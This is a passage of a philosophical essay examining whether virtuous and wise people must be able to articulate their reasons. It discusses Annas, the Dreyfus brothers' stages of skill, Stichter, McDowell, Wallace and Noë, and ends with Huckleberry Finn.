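Kurth (2018), in *Emotion, deliberation, and the skill model of virtuous agency*, objects on different grounds that Annas exaggerates how much deliberation people need in order to learn virtue and underestimates how much they need afterwards. Some philosophers and psychologists think that apparent moral deliberation only rationalises a decision that automatic processes have already made. Annas seems able to answer them by agreeing that virtuous people act without deliberating, but insisting that it took a lot of thought to become virtuous. Kurth, however, thinks that a certain kind of anxiety makes people stop and deliberate when their automatic responses cannot settle a decision. Martin Luther King is a possible example. He was uneasy about the Vietnam War for a long time before he denounced it at length in April 1967, and he had a great deal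 to weigh, including how his opposition would affect the civil rights movement.

Annas could accept much of this. A child whose father says "Leave your sister alone, she's tired" learns why to stop without having to deliberate. Annas's argument from learning requires teachers to give reasons, so she can agree with Kurth that learners deliberate less than she has suggested.

Annas can also allow that virtuous people sometimes hesitate. On her view, virtuous people differ from self-controlled people in acting without inner conflict, but she means conflict between doing the right thing and wanting to do something else. King's difficulty was at least partly that he had to work out what the right thing was.

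Kurth's objection could both weaken and support the claim that wise people can explain themselves. If people learn virtue with little deliberation, more of their judgment may come from experience that they can't put into words. But if wise people deliberate over hard decisions, which are the ones others are most likely to ask about, they will often have considered the arguments explicitly and so will have something to say.

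### Good people with little education

Many people find Annas's view elitist. Consider a man who left school at fourteen and now looks after his wife, who has dementia. Every Sunday she lays the table for friends who died years ago, and he lets her. When a visitor asks why he lets her, he shrugs. If a virtuous person has to justify her decisions from general principles, the husband seems to rank below a well-read neighbour who could lecture on dignity but couldn't cope with a week of caring for her. In *Stupid Goodness*, Cullity thinks that some people respond admirably to reasons they can't articulate, and that this is an important part of moral life, though it has its limits.

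Annas does not think education makes people virtuous. In a passage that DRMacIver quotes, she says that anyone can go on enlarging their understanding. She thinks most people fail to because they don't want to lose the comfort of belonging. They would have to admit that their family is dishonest or that their country is jingoistic, so they make excuses instead. Educated people can do this too, and may be better at it. Annas also thinks that hardly anyone meets her standard, so the well-read neighbour has probably failed as well. *The phenomenology of virtue* ends by remarking that most of us have only a dim idea of what virtue is like, because we are not very virtuous.

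How far these replies succeed depends on what Annas asks the husband to explain. If a friend asked why he lets his wife lay the table but won't let her near the stove, he might say that plates can't hurt her and that she's happy doing it. That explains why the two cases differ, and he needs no education to say it. He may have shrugged at the visitor only because he thought the question was silly. He can meet the requirement that follows from the argument from learning. But neither he nor most philosophers could meet the 1995 requirement, which is to state the principles that define the whole field.

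The harder cases are people who can't put their reasons into words for anyone. DRMacIver reads Annas as denying that people with Down's syndrome can be virtuous. Many of them can explain their choices, so it would be strange to say this about all of them, but some people with severe intellectual disabilities cannot. DRMacIver also imagines someone who always does the right thing out of natural pleasantness, without striving for it, and suggests that such a person, if one existed, would be fully ethical but not virtuous. Annas could accept this description, but then virtue would be only one way of being good, and it would matter much less whether it requires the ability to explain.

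Annas could argue instead that the naturally pleasant person is worse off than he looks, because he has only lived among decent people. Someone who has never asked why his neighbours act as they do may follow them when they start to behave cruelly. This is a reasonable worry, but it rests on a prediction about how inarticulate people behave in bad company, and many articulate people have also followed their neighbours into cruelty.

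## Why do Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus and Matt Stichter deny that experts must explain themselves?

Annas thinks that learners need reasons to get beyond copying their teachers, and that virtuous people can still give those reasons later. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher, and his brother Stuart, an engineer, thought that rules and principles help people mainly while they are learning. Stichter later used their account of skill to argue against Annas.

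In *Towards a phenomenology of ethical expertise*, Dreyfus and Dreyfus (1991) complain that moral philosophers study judgments and neglect most of what good people do. They take examples from the philosopher Maurice Mandelbaum, such as noticing that someone is embarrassed and changing the subject, or seeing a child in danger and catching hold of his hand. Mandelbaum soon moved on to deliberate actions, for which people can readily give reasons, but the brothers think that unreflective responses make up most of everyday ethical life and that ethics should begin with them.

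But someone who caught the child's hand without thinking could presumably still say that the child was about to run into the road. So the brothers also need to explain how an expert could respond well without relying on anything she could state, and they do this in five stages.

### From rules to intuition

A novice follows rules about things she can recognise without experience. A student driver changes gear when the speedometer shows a certain speed. A new chess player learns how many points each piece is worth and exchanges pieces whenever she would capture more points than she loses. These rules soon fail. The car stalls on a hill when it is carrying a heavy load, and the chess player takes every piece that an opponent sacrifices for a better position.

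An advanced beginner notices things people can recognise only from experience, such as the sound of a racing engine or a weakness around the enemy king. Her instructor can now give her maxims like "shift up when the motor sounds like it is racing". He can't put the sound into words for someone who has never heard it, so he has to let her hear a few examples.

After a while the learner notices more details than she can keep track of, and at the competent stage she copes by choosing a plan. A competent driver on a curved motorway exit considers her speed, the road surface and how much time she has, and decides she is going too fast. Then she chooses between easing off the accelerator, taking her foot off it and braking. A competent chess player decides to attack the king and stops worrying about pieces he doesn't need for the attack. No one can give either of them a rule for choosing plans,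 so they care a great deal about how their choices turn out. The driver is shaken if she starts to skid, and the chess player feels his mistakes in the pit of his stomach.

The brothers think that people learn from these feelings what no rule could teach them. A proficient driver senses that she is going too fast for a wet bend, but still has to work out whether to brake. A proficient chess player, who is about as strong as a master, sees almost at once that he should attack but has to calculate how. Experts don't have to work out what to do. An expert driver just lifts her foot off the accelerator, and a grandmaster usually sees the best move when he looks at the board.

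If this is right, a competent driver may be better at explaining herself than an expert, because she weighed several factors and can list them. The expert weighed nothing, and any rule she quotes from her first driving lesson no longer has much to do with how she drives. Rousse and Dreyfus (2021), in *Revisiting the Six Stages of Skill Acquisition*, add the example of experienced cooks, who often struggle to break a familiar dish down into steps for a beginner. Rousse and Dreyfus don't regard this as a failure, and they think learners improve partly by letting go of rules and explanations.

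The brothers' most striking evidence is a demonstration with Julio Kaplan, an international master, the rank below grandmaster. Kaplan played chess at five seconds a move against a slightly weaker master while adding numbers he heard as beeps, about one number per second. He more than held his own over a series of games. The brothers conclude that he was playing by intuition, since the adding completely occupied his "analytical mind".

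Kaplan's games make it hard to believe that good chess always requires step-by-step analysis. But he was only one player, and the brothers give no scores. They also don't say how he did against the same opponent when he wasn't adding, so he may have played much worse than usual and still won because he was the stronger player. They don't show that someone who is adding can't analyse at all. Above all, they don't report asking Kaplan about his moves. He might have been able to explain most of them afterwards, as Annas's pianist might explain why she slowed down. Controlled research on experts is better evidence of whether they can do this.

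### The murderer at the door

If their account of skill is right, and in so far as ethical behaviour is a skill, the Dreyfus brothers expect people to learn it in similar stages. They imagine a child who has learned never to lie. A killer asks her where her friend is, she tells him the truth, and the friend dies. Out of guilt and regret she looks for a better maxim, such as never lying except when the truth might get someone seriously hurt. Sometimes she regrets following that one too. With enough experience, she tells the truth or lies depending on the situation, without consulting any maxim.

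The brothers admit that the example is greatly oversimplified. The example makes it plausible that no short list of maxims would serve a good person in every case, but it doesn't suggest that she would be unable to give her reasons. If someone asked the grown woman why she lied to a killer, she would say that he wanted to murder her friend. She could probably also say why she told the truth to the friend's landlord the next day. The brothers mainly argue against the idea that principles lie behind expert responses. One can give up that idea and still expect a wise person to say what mattered and why it mattered in this case and not in another.

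The Dreyfus brothers also disagree with the American philosopher John Dewey, who thought that better people are more likely to be perplexed by new and complicated situations. They reply that complicated situations need not be unfamiliar. A chess grandmaster can handle a complicated position without deliberating because he has met many like it. They quote the basketball player Larry Bird, who said he had often passed the ball and only realised it a moment later. They therefore expect people to deliberate less as they become wiser.

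This seems right about tact or patience, which people practise every day. It is less convincing about decisions that people rarely face. A driver goes round thousands of bends, but most people decide only once or twice whether to end a marriage or turn off a parent's ventilator.

### Kohlberg's stages and Amy's answer

The brothers were also arguing against the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg, who held that everyone's moral judgment develops through the same stages, grouped into three levels. At the lowest level, people try to satisfy their needs and avoid punishment. At the middle level, they conform, first to what most people do and later to fixed rules that preserve the social order. At the highest level, they decide from universal principles. Kohlberg presented people with dilemmas and scored how they justified their answers. In one dilemma, a man called Heinz must decide whether to steal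 a drug that would save his wife's life but that he cannot afford. Men at the highest stage tended to say that he should, because the right to life is more basic than the right to property.

On Kohlberg's scale, someone who always did the right thing but could not justify it from principles would never count as fully mature. The philosopher Jürgen Habermas cited Kohlberg's findings to support his view that detached moral reasoning is superior to intuition. Men also generally scored higher than women, and the psychologist Carol Gilligan objected that the data behind this result had a male bias.

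Gilligan described a girl called Amy, who thought about how Heinz's wife would go on needing him, rather than treating his problem as a conflict between rights. Amy wanted to keep the druggist on good terms with the couple, and trusted that a solution would follow if someone explained the problem to him well enough.

Dreyfus and Dreyfus think Gilligan understood Amy better than Kohlberg would have, but was wrong to try to state the principle behind Amy's answer, because they think there was none. According to Gilligan, many women could not explain the rationale for their moral responses. When she asked about their principles, some said things like wanting to make the world a better place. The brothers expected such empty answers, because they think a chess master has no rule that explains his moves either. They therefore reverse Kohlberg's ranking. In their view, someone who steps back from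 a situation to apply universal principles is like a merely competent chess player, while someone who responds with care to the particular people involved shows mature practical wisdom.

The interviews are weak evidence for this. A person with terrible judgment could also say that she wants to make the world a better place, so the brothers would need to know how these women behaved to tell whether they were experts. Amy could say what she thought mattered, even though she didn't rank one right above another. Her answer is a problem for Annas's 1995 requirement to justify decisions from general principles, but not for the more modest requirement to say why one case differs from another.

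The brothers make a better point when they say that Habermas must explain why people who master ethics should move towards detached reasoning if people who master other skills move away from it. One possible answer is that people owe each other justifications in ethics but not in chess.

### What the brothers concede

The brothers accept part of that answer. They write that "we must resort to universal principles" if we want to justify what we do as right, and not merely do what the wisest people in our culture have shown to be appropriate. They also think we can legitimately criticise a culture's customs as unjust, but they don't claim that their account of skill provides grounds for such criticism.

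The Dreyfus brothers also concede that experts need principles in situations outside their experience. Composers of chess problems deliberately arrange the pieces in ways that would not come up in a normal game, so even a master has to analyse the position. Someone in an overcrowded lifeboat may likewise have to fall back on ethical principles. The brothers expect the resulting decisions to be crude, because no one has refined them by living through many such cases.

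An expert may also hesitate in a familiar situation. She might be torn between two responses, or feel sure of one but worry that she is in a rut. The brothers say she will then examine her intuition instead of replacing it with a principle. If she can, she waits for more information until only one response seems right. She goes back over how she came to see the situation, and looks again at details she had thought unimportant. A wise expert who still feels sure will talk to people who disagree, and each will tell the story that led them to their view. They may never agree, but the brothers think experts who share a culture should be able to understand and appreciate each other's decisions.

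This brings the brothers much closer to Annas than their remarks about chess suggest. Suppose another nurse on the cancer ward would have told the patient about his scan at once. The nurse who waited might describe how, the week before, a doctor mentioned surgery and the man nodded at everything but remembered none of it. That would explain her decision without stating a principle. If wise people talk this way to those who disagree with them, they can explain at least some of their choices when it matters.

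Rousse and Dreyfus complain that critics have caricatured the theory by ignoring a condition in it. The theory says that experts act without making decisions only "when things are proceeding normally". At other times they may calculate from rules, as beginners do, or try to improve on an intuition they already have. Rousse and Dreyfus still hold that experts often respond without being able to say how or why.

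### Stichter's case against Annas

Annas exempts skills such as gardening, so her comparison depends on other skills requiring explanation. In his 2007 paper, Stichter objects that she assumes such skills exist without arguing that they do. Her only example is medicine, which she supports by quoting Socrates, whose view of medicine other Greeks disputed. If no skill has the structure that Annas describes, she can still say that virtue has it, but she can't support this by comparing virtue with skill.

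Stichter then offers a counterexample from Benner, who applied the Dreyfus brothers' account to nursing. Benner quotes a psychiatric nurse with more than fifteen years' experience, whose judgment both doctors and nurses respected. The nurse would tell doctors that a patient was psychotic without always knowing how to justify it. "But I am never wrong," she said. She doubted that what she noticed could be described. Stichter says she was reliably correct, though probably not always. She would not be an expert by Annas's standard, and Stichter thinks that is the wrong conclusion.

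He is surely right that the nurse has a skill, but the example is less decisive than it looks. He reports her reputation and her confidence, but not how often her diagnoses were correct. The nurse says that she doesn't *always* know how to justify her judgment, which suggests that she sometimes does. She might also have been able to say that a patient kept breaking off to listen to something, even if a doctor would have wanted more. And recognising psychosis is different from deciding whether to hold someone in hospital against his will, which calls for ethical judgment. The example doesn't show that she could make that decision well without being able to give reasons.

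Stichter also explains why people would demand reasons from moral experts even if expertise didn't require them. If a chess master can say only that he saw the right move, no one doubts his expertise as long as he keeps winning. In ethics the stakes are higher, success is harder to recognise and people disagree about who the experts are. People also need explicit rules to draft laws and make policy. Stichter concludes that these are good reasons to ask for explanations, but someone can act well without being able to provide them.

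He thus accepts a social requirement to explain, and perhaps an evidential one, but rejects the constitutive requirement. Annas could agree with everything he says about laws and policy and still hold that a wise person understands her reasons well enough to state them. His explanation of the demand for reasons therefore helps him only if cases like the nurse's already show that expertise doesn't require explanation.

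### How Stichter's view changed

Eight years later, Stichter criticised both sides in *Philosophical and Psychological Accounts of Expertise and Experts*. He thinks the Dreyfus brothers neglect how people improve. Many people reach an acceptable standard and stay there, however many years they carry on. To get better, they have to pick out a particular weakness, practise things they can't yet do and look for feedback. Experts have to keep doing this or their skill declines. A nurse who wants to get better at breaking bad news might have to notice that she talks too much when patients start to cry. She can hardly work on this unless she can describe it, at least to herself.

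Stichter also says that research doesn't show that experts can never explain their actions accurately, only that we can't rely on them to do so. In his chapter *Virtue as a Skill*, he leaves open whether to drop the articulacy requirement or to keep it for virtue alone. In his 2018 book, *The Skillfulness of Virtue*, he is wary of any view that denies real virtue to people who can't "fully articulate" their reasons. It is much easier to accept that a virtuous person might be unable to explain her reasons fully than that she might have nothing to say. For example, a nurse may be able to say a good deal about why she waited for one patient's family and not for another's without fully articulating her reasons.

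Stichter's view of practical wisdom also limits what his examples can prove. In the chapter, he says that the knowledge of what is good and bad for people doesn't seem to fit the model of a skill. More recently, Stichter (2023) suggested that wisdom may be the product of several interrelated skills. On either view, chess masters and psychiatric nurses are at best evidence about part of wisdom. They suggest that someone can judge well how to reach a goal without being able to explain the judgment, but they don't show that a mother who can't explain her reasons could judge well whether a job abroad was worth leaving her children for.

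Woodcock (2021), in *Thinking the Right Way (at the Right Time) about Virtues and Skills*, agrees with Stichter that someone could be virtuous without being able to give reasons for every choice. Woodcock asks whether Stichter would also say that it is sometimes better not to have the reasons available. For example, you could take a friend to lunch or spend the same time and money on food or medicine for a stranger who will otherwise die. The stranger's need seems more important each time you compare the two, but if you always act on that comparison, you will end up with no friends. A good life includes loyalty to friends, which may be hard to maintain if you always have these arguments in mind. Woodcock suggests that moral education should perhaps teach people not to think about such arguments at times. Philosophers call a theory "self-effacing" if it implies that people should not think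 about it when they act, and most defenders of virtue ethics deny that theirs is.

Annas would reply that a virtuous person need only be able to give her reasons if someone asks. Woodcock answers that just having them available might interfere. But only some reasons would interfere in his example. Thinking "She's my friend and she's had a bad month" would lead you to go to the restaurant, whereas a general theory of how much people owe to strangers might not. You could also work out the theory later. The example may show that people should sometimes stop justifying themselves for a few hours, but not that a wise person could do without any explanation.

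### Who identifies an expert who cannot explain herself?

Everyone can agree that Kaplan was an expert because he won games, and that a driver who skids off the road has failed. In ethics, according to Dreyfus and Dreyfus, an expert does what "those who already are accepted as ethical experts do and approve". They admit that this answer is circular, but "not viciously so". To become an expert, a learner needs a talent for seeing the same similarities between situations that existing experts see, and must feel satisfaction or regret when her community thinks she should. Dreyfus and Dreyfus compare her to a learner driver, who must be frightened by skidding. Someone who enjoyed skidding might become a stunt driver but would never fit in on ordinary roads.

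The circle is harmless as a description of how people learn, because apprentices in every trade begin by trying to please people who are already good at it. In chess, however, games also test the teachers. If a group of masters admired one another's style but kept losing to outsiders, everyone would soon know they were not very good.

A girl might grow up in a town where all the respected people think that a marriage between a black woman and a white man is shameful. She learns to feel disgust when her elders do and regret when they disapprove of her. By the brothers' test she becomes an ethical expert, and her cousin, who sees nothing wrong with the marriage, is a poor learner. The brothers allow people to criticise customs as unjust, so they could reply that the cousin may criticise the town's. But then their test identifies experts in the town's customs, who may not be wise. The cousin's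 criticism also needs what the brothers call "an independent source of justification", and she can hardly offer that without giving reasons.

Rousse and Dreyfus unintentionally give a milder example. Men used to spread their legs on buses and trains without thinking, and some now think twice because other passengers have shamed them for it. Rousse and Dreyfus present this as a case of changing norms disrupting an everyday skill. A woman with too little room in the next seat might say that the men had always been sitting badly, and that years of practice had not taught them this.

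Disagreement doesn't show who the experts are either. The brothers hold that two ethical experts with different histories may respond differently to identical situations, and need not come to agree. Two chess masters who disagree about a position can play it out. But if one respected nurse would have waited for the daughter and another would not, the brothers offer no way to tell whether one of them is wrong.

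Stichter avoids the circle by distinguishing between having expertise and being credited with it. Someone stranded alone on an island for ten years could become an expert at fishing without anyone else knowing. People can also credit someone with expertise that he lacks. Rousse and Dreyfus describe a case of people failing to recognise expertise when they needed it. In 1949 Wagner Dodge was leading a team of firefighters away from a grass fire at Mann Gulch in Montana, and the flames were gaining on them. He lit another fire in the grass around them and told his men to lie down where it had burned. They thought he had gone mad. Dodge lay down in the ashes and lived, but thirteen of his men died.

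Dodge was an expert whether or not his men believed him, and his survival showed that he had been right. The man on the island can also tell from his catch whether he is improving. Neither example shows how to recognise ethical expertise when there is no such result. Stichter cites the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who holds that people develop reliable intuitions only with practice, in a regular environment that gives them quick and clear feedback. Kahneman thinks that people who predict stock prices lack such an environment. In a passage from the 2018 book that Woodcock quotes, Stichter says that "living well" is such a broad and vague target that it is hard to tell whether one is hitting it.

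Stichter suggests that feedback comes sooner with narrower virtues such as kindness. This seems right, and it would let us identify some experts who can't explain themselves. If a colleague watched the nurse for a year and saw that patients took in what she told them, asked sensible questions and trusted her afterwards, he would have good evidence that she knew when to speak, even if her only explanation was "it wasn't the moment". But he could not tell from the patients' reactions whether she was entitled to delay telling a man about his own scan, which is what the man's son wanted to know.

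## Can good judgment be rational if no general principle captures it?

Annas expects wise people to be able to state their reasons, while the Dreyfus brothers think that experts have mostly outgrown the rules they learned. The philosopher John McDowell takes a position between them, holding that a kind person always acts for a reason, but that no one, however articulate, could write down principles containing everything the kind person knows. The philosopher Iris Murdoch, whom McDowell admired, wrote in *The Idea of Perfection*, in The Yale Review, that it must be possible to do justice both to Socrates and to "the virtuous peasant", and McDowell's view is one attempt to do so.

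McDowell (1979), in *Virtue and Reason*, contrasts a lioness who defends her cubs by instinct with a kind person who notices that the situation calls for something and does it for that reason. He calls this a reliable sensitivity and compares it with perception. A person can have this sensitivity without having the concept of kindness. Someone who breaks off a conversation to sit with a crying guest, and on another day hands in a lost wallet, may think of each act only as "the thing to do", though an observer can call the first kind and the second honest.

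Stichter suspects that Annas had McDowell in mind when she rejected the idea of virtue as a "non-generalizable sensitivity". If so, the phrase is unfair to him. The kind person he describes responds well to situations unlike any she has met before, so her sensitivity does generalise. McDowell denies only that anyone could turn it into a formula.

### Why McDowell thinks there is no rulebook for kindness

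McDowell argues against the view that a wise person knows some universal principles, notices the facts of her situation and deduces what to do. He says that however carefully you drew up the principles, applying them mechanically would eventually seem wrong in some case, and not necessarily because you had changed your mind. Suppose the hospital made a protocol out of the nurse's principle about waiting until patients have the support they want. Soon a patient asks for his brother, who shouts at him. The ward adds an exception for relatives who upset the patient. The next patient's wife upsets him by crying, but he is right to want her there.

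According to McDowell, people resist this conclusion because they assume a rational person must be consistent, and that consistency means following a rule someone could state. He answers with an example from Ludwig Wittgenstein. A pupil learns to add 2 and writes 2, 4, 6 and so on correctly up to 1,000. Then he writes 1,004 and 1,008, and insists he is going on in the same way. Nothing he did earlier ruled this out. He may even have said he was adding 2 each time, but evidently he meant something else by it.

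McDowell thinks teachers are right to be confident that pupils who have learned to keep adding 2 will write 1,002 after 1,000. But he thinks this confidence rests on a shared sense of what counts as doing the same thing, which no formula can replace. If even arithmetic depends on that shared sense, we can't call kindness irrational for depending on it too.

McDowell admits in a note that the comparison with mathematics is limited, because mathematics has no hard cases in which people go on disagreeing after they have run out of arguments. Two nurses who care equally about a patient might disagree in this way about when to tell him bad news. The example of the pupil makes it plausible that a judgment can be rational without a formula behind it, but it doesn't help us decide which nurse is right.

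Wallace (1991), in *Virtue, Reason, and Principle*, objects that McDowell somewhat caricatures philosophers who believe in principles, since they need not think that anyone applies them mechanically. T. M. Scanlon, for example, thinks that moral reasoning appeals to a desire to act in ways we can justify to others, on grounds that no one could reasonably reject. A nurse could state that principle, but she would need a lot of judgment to work out what a frightened man could reasonably reject. Wallace seems right. McDowell has a good case against the idea that a code could replace a wise person's judgment, but he hasn't shown that wise people have no use for principles or that they couldn't state some.

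### What a kind person can still explain

In one of McDowell's examples, someone misses an enjoyable party to talk to a friend who is in trouble and would welcome comfort. She cares about her friends and has noticed that one of them needs her. On another evening she might care and notice just as much, but rightly do something else because she had promised to look after her sister's children. To understand her fully, we have to know why her friend's trouble stood out for her on this occasion. McDowell thinks we could not learn this from any ranking of her concerns drawn up in advance. We have to share, or at least understand, her way of seeing the situation.

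McDowell thus gives up the highest demands for articulacy. His kind person doesn't need a principle that settles every case, let alone the unified grasp of a whole field that Annas asked for in 1995, and she may be unable to prove to a critic that she is right. But he thinks that rough generalisations are possible, and that someone reduced to asking "Don't you see?" can often say more, for example by describing the situation in a way that brings out what matters or by explaining the point of a concept like kindness. He insists that such arguments are appeals to reason even though they don't compel agreement as a proof does. His kind person also easily reaches the lowest level of articulacy, since if she stayed with her friend because he was in trouble, she was aware that he was in trouble.

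He does not say that she must be able to explain why one case differs from another, but Wallace thinks she must. Wallace imagines a driver who stops on her way home to help a stranger push his car out of the snow. It would be wrong for her to stop if she were taking a badly injured friend to hospital. Wallace doesn't expect her to derive this from a principle, or to be thinking of the justification as she drives. But if she couldn't point to any morally significant difference between the two journeys, he would doubt that she had a conception of how to live that could guide her through complicated situations.

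Wallace therefore suggests thinking of McDowell's virtuous person as a connoisseur. A wine connoisseur has no procedure for grading every wine, but she can say what makes each bottle good or bad. The comparison helps show how a judgment can be based on reasons without being based on principles. It also requires more than McDowell's remark about "the thing to do", because a connoisseur must be able to say more about a wine than that it was the one to drink.

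Wallace worries that the comparison works only where connoisseurs largely agree. If wine experts disagreed widely about which wines were good, we would doubt that they had good reasons for their judgments. People in modern societies do disagree widely about what virtue requires. This is a real problem, but less serious for connoisseurs than for the Dreyfus brothers' experts, because when two connoisseurs disagree, each can say what she tasted, and an outsider can taste the wine again with that in mind.

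### Was the reason at work before anyone asked?

In *Mind, reason, and being-in-the-world*, Dennis (2015) traces a long dispute between Hubert Dreyfus and McDowell to Dreyfus's 2005 presidential address to the American Philosophical Association. Dreyfus at first assumed that the wise person McDowell described applied general concepts to her situation. In *Response to McDowell*, Dreyfus (2007) admits that he misread him. McDowell's concepts can be specific to a situation, as when a carpenter notices that this hammer is too heavy for this job.

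They still disagree about what happens when the hammer is fine and the carpenter just hammers. McDowell holds that her capacity for thought is at work even then. He means that she can think about what she perceives, not that she silently comments on each blow. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *Mind, Reason, and Being-in-the-World*, a collection of essays on the dispute, gives the example of someone who sees a shade of colour she has no name for but can still remember it and reason about it.

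Dreyfus thinks that people stop using concepts when they are completely absorbed in what they are doing. He once heard a chess grandmaster say that, under extreme time pressure, his arm sometimes goes out and makes a move before he can take in the position. In another paper, *The return of the myth of the mental*, Dreyfus says that people who monitor their actions as they perform them are competent at best. He also accuses McDowell of confusing having a capacity with using it. For example, a woman who can speak French isn't using that ability whenever she opens a door.

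Suppose a chess master makes a quick move and, when asked why, points to an undefended pawn and says "because of this." The philosopher Alva Noë says that, on Dreyfus's view, her answer is no evidence that the pawn was her reason when she moved. Seeing a refrigerator light on when you open the door likewise doesn't show that it was on while the door was shut.

Noë replies that Dreyfus and the people he criticises both assume that understanding can guide an action only through an explicit judgment. A baseball player can play by the rules without thinking about them. Noë thinks the player acts under their influence as long as he can consult them or argue about them when he needs to. Noë also thinks that a chess master who points at the board and says "look!" has given the kind of reason we should want. "Stand over there" can be a precise instruction even if no one could specify the spot to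 the millimetre. An expert can also stay absorbed in her activity when she has to stop and think, which Dreyfus denies. For example, clearing up a misunderstanding and carrying on is part of being good at conversation.

Noë is right that a reason can depend on the particular position on the board. But he says that the rules' influence is normative, not causal, which leaves open whether the undefended pawn caused the master's move. The pawn might have made the move good without her noticing it.

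One could test her explanation by waiting a month, setting up the same pieces with the pawn defended, and again giving her only a few seconds. If she plays a different move, and the same thing happens with other pairs of positions that differ only in this way, undefended pawns were probably affecting her moves before anyone asked her to explain them. If she plays the same move, her explanation was probably wrong. This wouldn't settle whether she was using concepts, since Dreyfus could say that she responded to the pawn without thinking of it as anything. But it would show whether to believe her explanation, which someone who wants to learn from her needs to know.

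Even if Dreyfus is right about absorbed action, experts may be able to explain it accurately. Bergamin (2016) defends a version of Dreyfus's view on which people must translate what they experience in practice before they can use it in conceptual thought, but a translation can be accurate. McDowell takes Aristotle's account of deliberation to be about reconstructing reasons that people did not always think out in advance. On his view, people can put a reason into words for the first time afterwards without making it up.

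It is also doubtful how much of practical wisdom resembles a grandmaster reaching out to make a move. Van Grunsven points out that Dreyfus treats practical wisdom as a kind of absorbed coping and deliberation as detached from the situation, which makes it hard to hold wise people accountable for what they do. Dreyfus says he takes responsibility for his absorbed actions because he could break them off. The nurse, too, could have broken off her wait at any moment in that hour and a half. That helps explain why the patient is entitled to ask her for a reason, but not how she could give one.

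### Seeing what to do, or only seeming to

Hasselberger's alternative to both Annas's and Dreyfus's accounts of skill distinguishes propositional knowledge, which people can state, from a broader conceptual understanding that they use in skilled action. The nurse might have this broader understanding of fear. She can tell a patient who has gone quiet to think from one who has gone quiet because he has stopped taking anything in, whatever the patient's age or temperament. If the junior colleague asked how, she might mention a few signs, none of which she would rely on by itself. It would be odd to say that she lacks the concept of a frightened patient, or that her understanding consists of the few sentences she can produce. Hasselberger thinks there are important limits to what people can put into words, both in ethics and in other skills.

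But prejudice can feel much the same. A landlord may "just see" that an applicant is unreliable, and reach that judgment more often when the applicant has a foreign accent. If someone asked him how he knew, he might sound much like the nurse.

McDowell accuses intuitionists, who think that people can know some moral truths directly, of borrowing the credibility of perception. Daniel Jacobson argued in 2005 that virtue ethicists who talk about "seeing" what to do can best avoid the same charge by treating virtue as practical know-how. A sailor uses know-how to see that a squall is coming, and there is nothing mysterious about that. But Jacobson thinks that virtue ethicists would then have to give up their most idealised claims about virtuous people. McDowell seems to make such claims when he says that a genuine virtue produces only right conduct, and that no one can fully have one virtue without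 having them all. Practical skill doesn't meet either standard, since a good sailor sometimes misreads the sky and may be bad at mending sails.

If virtuous people are as fallible as sailors, an intuition they can't explain may be mistaken, and like the landlord, they may never find out.

Cullity asks what entitles us to trust our judgment that we are responding to good reasons if we can't say what they are. He thinks we can lose an argument without having to give up our judgment. If someone clever and malicious outwits us, it may make more sense to distrust our debating skills than to trust his moral judgment. But if we persistently fail to describe a reason and other people deny that there is one, we have grounds for doubt. McDowell also recommends humility, because selfish fantasies distort what people see.

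An explanation alone would not make the landlord more trustworthy, since he could easily say that he had concerns about the applicant's references. He would find it harder to evade a contrasting case, such as his wife asking whether he would have turned down someone with the same references who spoke the way he does. She can ask this, and he can realise that the answer is no, without a theory of fairness.

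### Contrasts, examples and stories

Contrasting cases can also support a judgment, as when the nurse explains why she waited for the man's daughter but not for the woman's husband. A philosopher who believes in principles might say that her explanation contains one. If she waited because the man stops listening when he is frightened, she must think that staff should do the same for every patient who reacts that way.

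McDowell can answer that she is committed to something weaker. If she tells the next frightened patient at once, she needs to be able to say what was different, for example that he was about to sign a consent form. She could draw distinctions like this for years without arriving at a rule that settles the next case. Bakhurst (2022), in *Categorical Moral Requirements*, defends McDowell against the related objection that moral reasons, as McDowell conceives them, are incomplete unless pure practical reason supports them. Bakhurst replies that ordinary moral reasons don't need this support.

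But not every difference between two cases is a reason to treat them differently. If the nurse said that she waited for the man because his bed was by the window, she would have distinguished the two cases but not justified her choice. The colleague must be able to see why a difference matters, and if he can't, she has to say more.

Examples depend on the listener even more than contrasts do. McDowell thinks that people learn to judge well by hearing what to do in a few cases, with some talk about why, and then going on to new ones. The examples imply an "and so on", which works only if the learner has understood them. After three of the nurse's cases, her colleague might wrongly conclude that she waits for daughters. A fourth case, in which she sent a daughter home, would correct him faster than a principle about support, which he could misunderstand just as he misunderstood the first three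 cases.

A story can help someone who knows the principle but doesn't want to apply it to himself. In the Bible, King David sleeps with another man's wife and then arranges for her husband to die in battle. The prophet Nathan tells him about a rich man with large flocks who took a poor man's only lamb to feed a guest. David says the rich man deserves to die, and Nathan replies that David is that man. David presumably already knew that adultery and murder were wrong, but the story led him to judge what he had done before he realised it was about him.

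Whether Nathan was reasoning with David depends partly on what we call reasoning. In *Expert moral intuition and its development*, Lacewing describes a similar disagreement between the psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Darcia Narvaez about imagining a situation from someone else's point of view. Haidt says this triggers new intuitions and isn't recognisable as formal reasoning. Narvaez largely agrees, but thinks seeking out other viewpoints and resolving the conflicts they produce is an achievement of reason.

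Narvaez's broader use of the word suits Nathan's story, because David could have argued with it. He could have said that kings have rights that rich farmers don't, and Nathan would have had to explain why that made no difference. Stories can also mislead people. A vivid account of a crime by one immigrant may make a man afraid of the immigrant next door. If he thinks the story gives him a reason to be afraid, he should be able to say what his neighbour has in common with the criminal. If they share only a nationality, it gives him no such reason.

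## Can someone act well for reasons they cannot state?

McDowell's kind person may have no principle to offer, but she knows her friend is in trouble and thinks comforting him is the thing to do. Some philosophers think a person can act well with much less. Their favourite example is Huckleberry Finn, the narrator of Mark Twain's 1884 novel, who seems to do the right thing while believing it is wrong.

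Huck Finn, a boy of thirteen or fourteen, has run away from home and is travelling down the Mississippi on a raft with Jim, who has escaped from slavery. When they think they are close to a free state, Jim says he will save up to buy his wife and children, and will have the children stolen if their owner refuses to sell. Huck is shocked. He grew up in Missouri, where slavery was legal, and thinks he is helping to rob Jim's owner, Miss Watson, who never did him any harm. He decides to turn Jim in, which makes him feel "light as a feather", and sets off for the shore in a canoe. Jim calls after him that Huck is his only friend. Then two armed men looking for runaways ask Huck whether the man on his raft is black or white. Huck tries to tell the truth and can't. He says the man is white, and afterwards despises himself for being weak.

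Bennett (1974), in *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn*, reads this as a conflict between sympathy and a bad morality, which sympathy wins. He points out that Huck has arguments for turning Jim in, such as that Jim belongs to Miss Watson, but only feelings against it. Jim's words make Huck feel sick and, as he puts it, "take the tuck all out of me".

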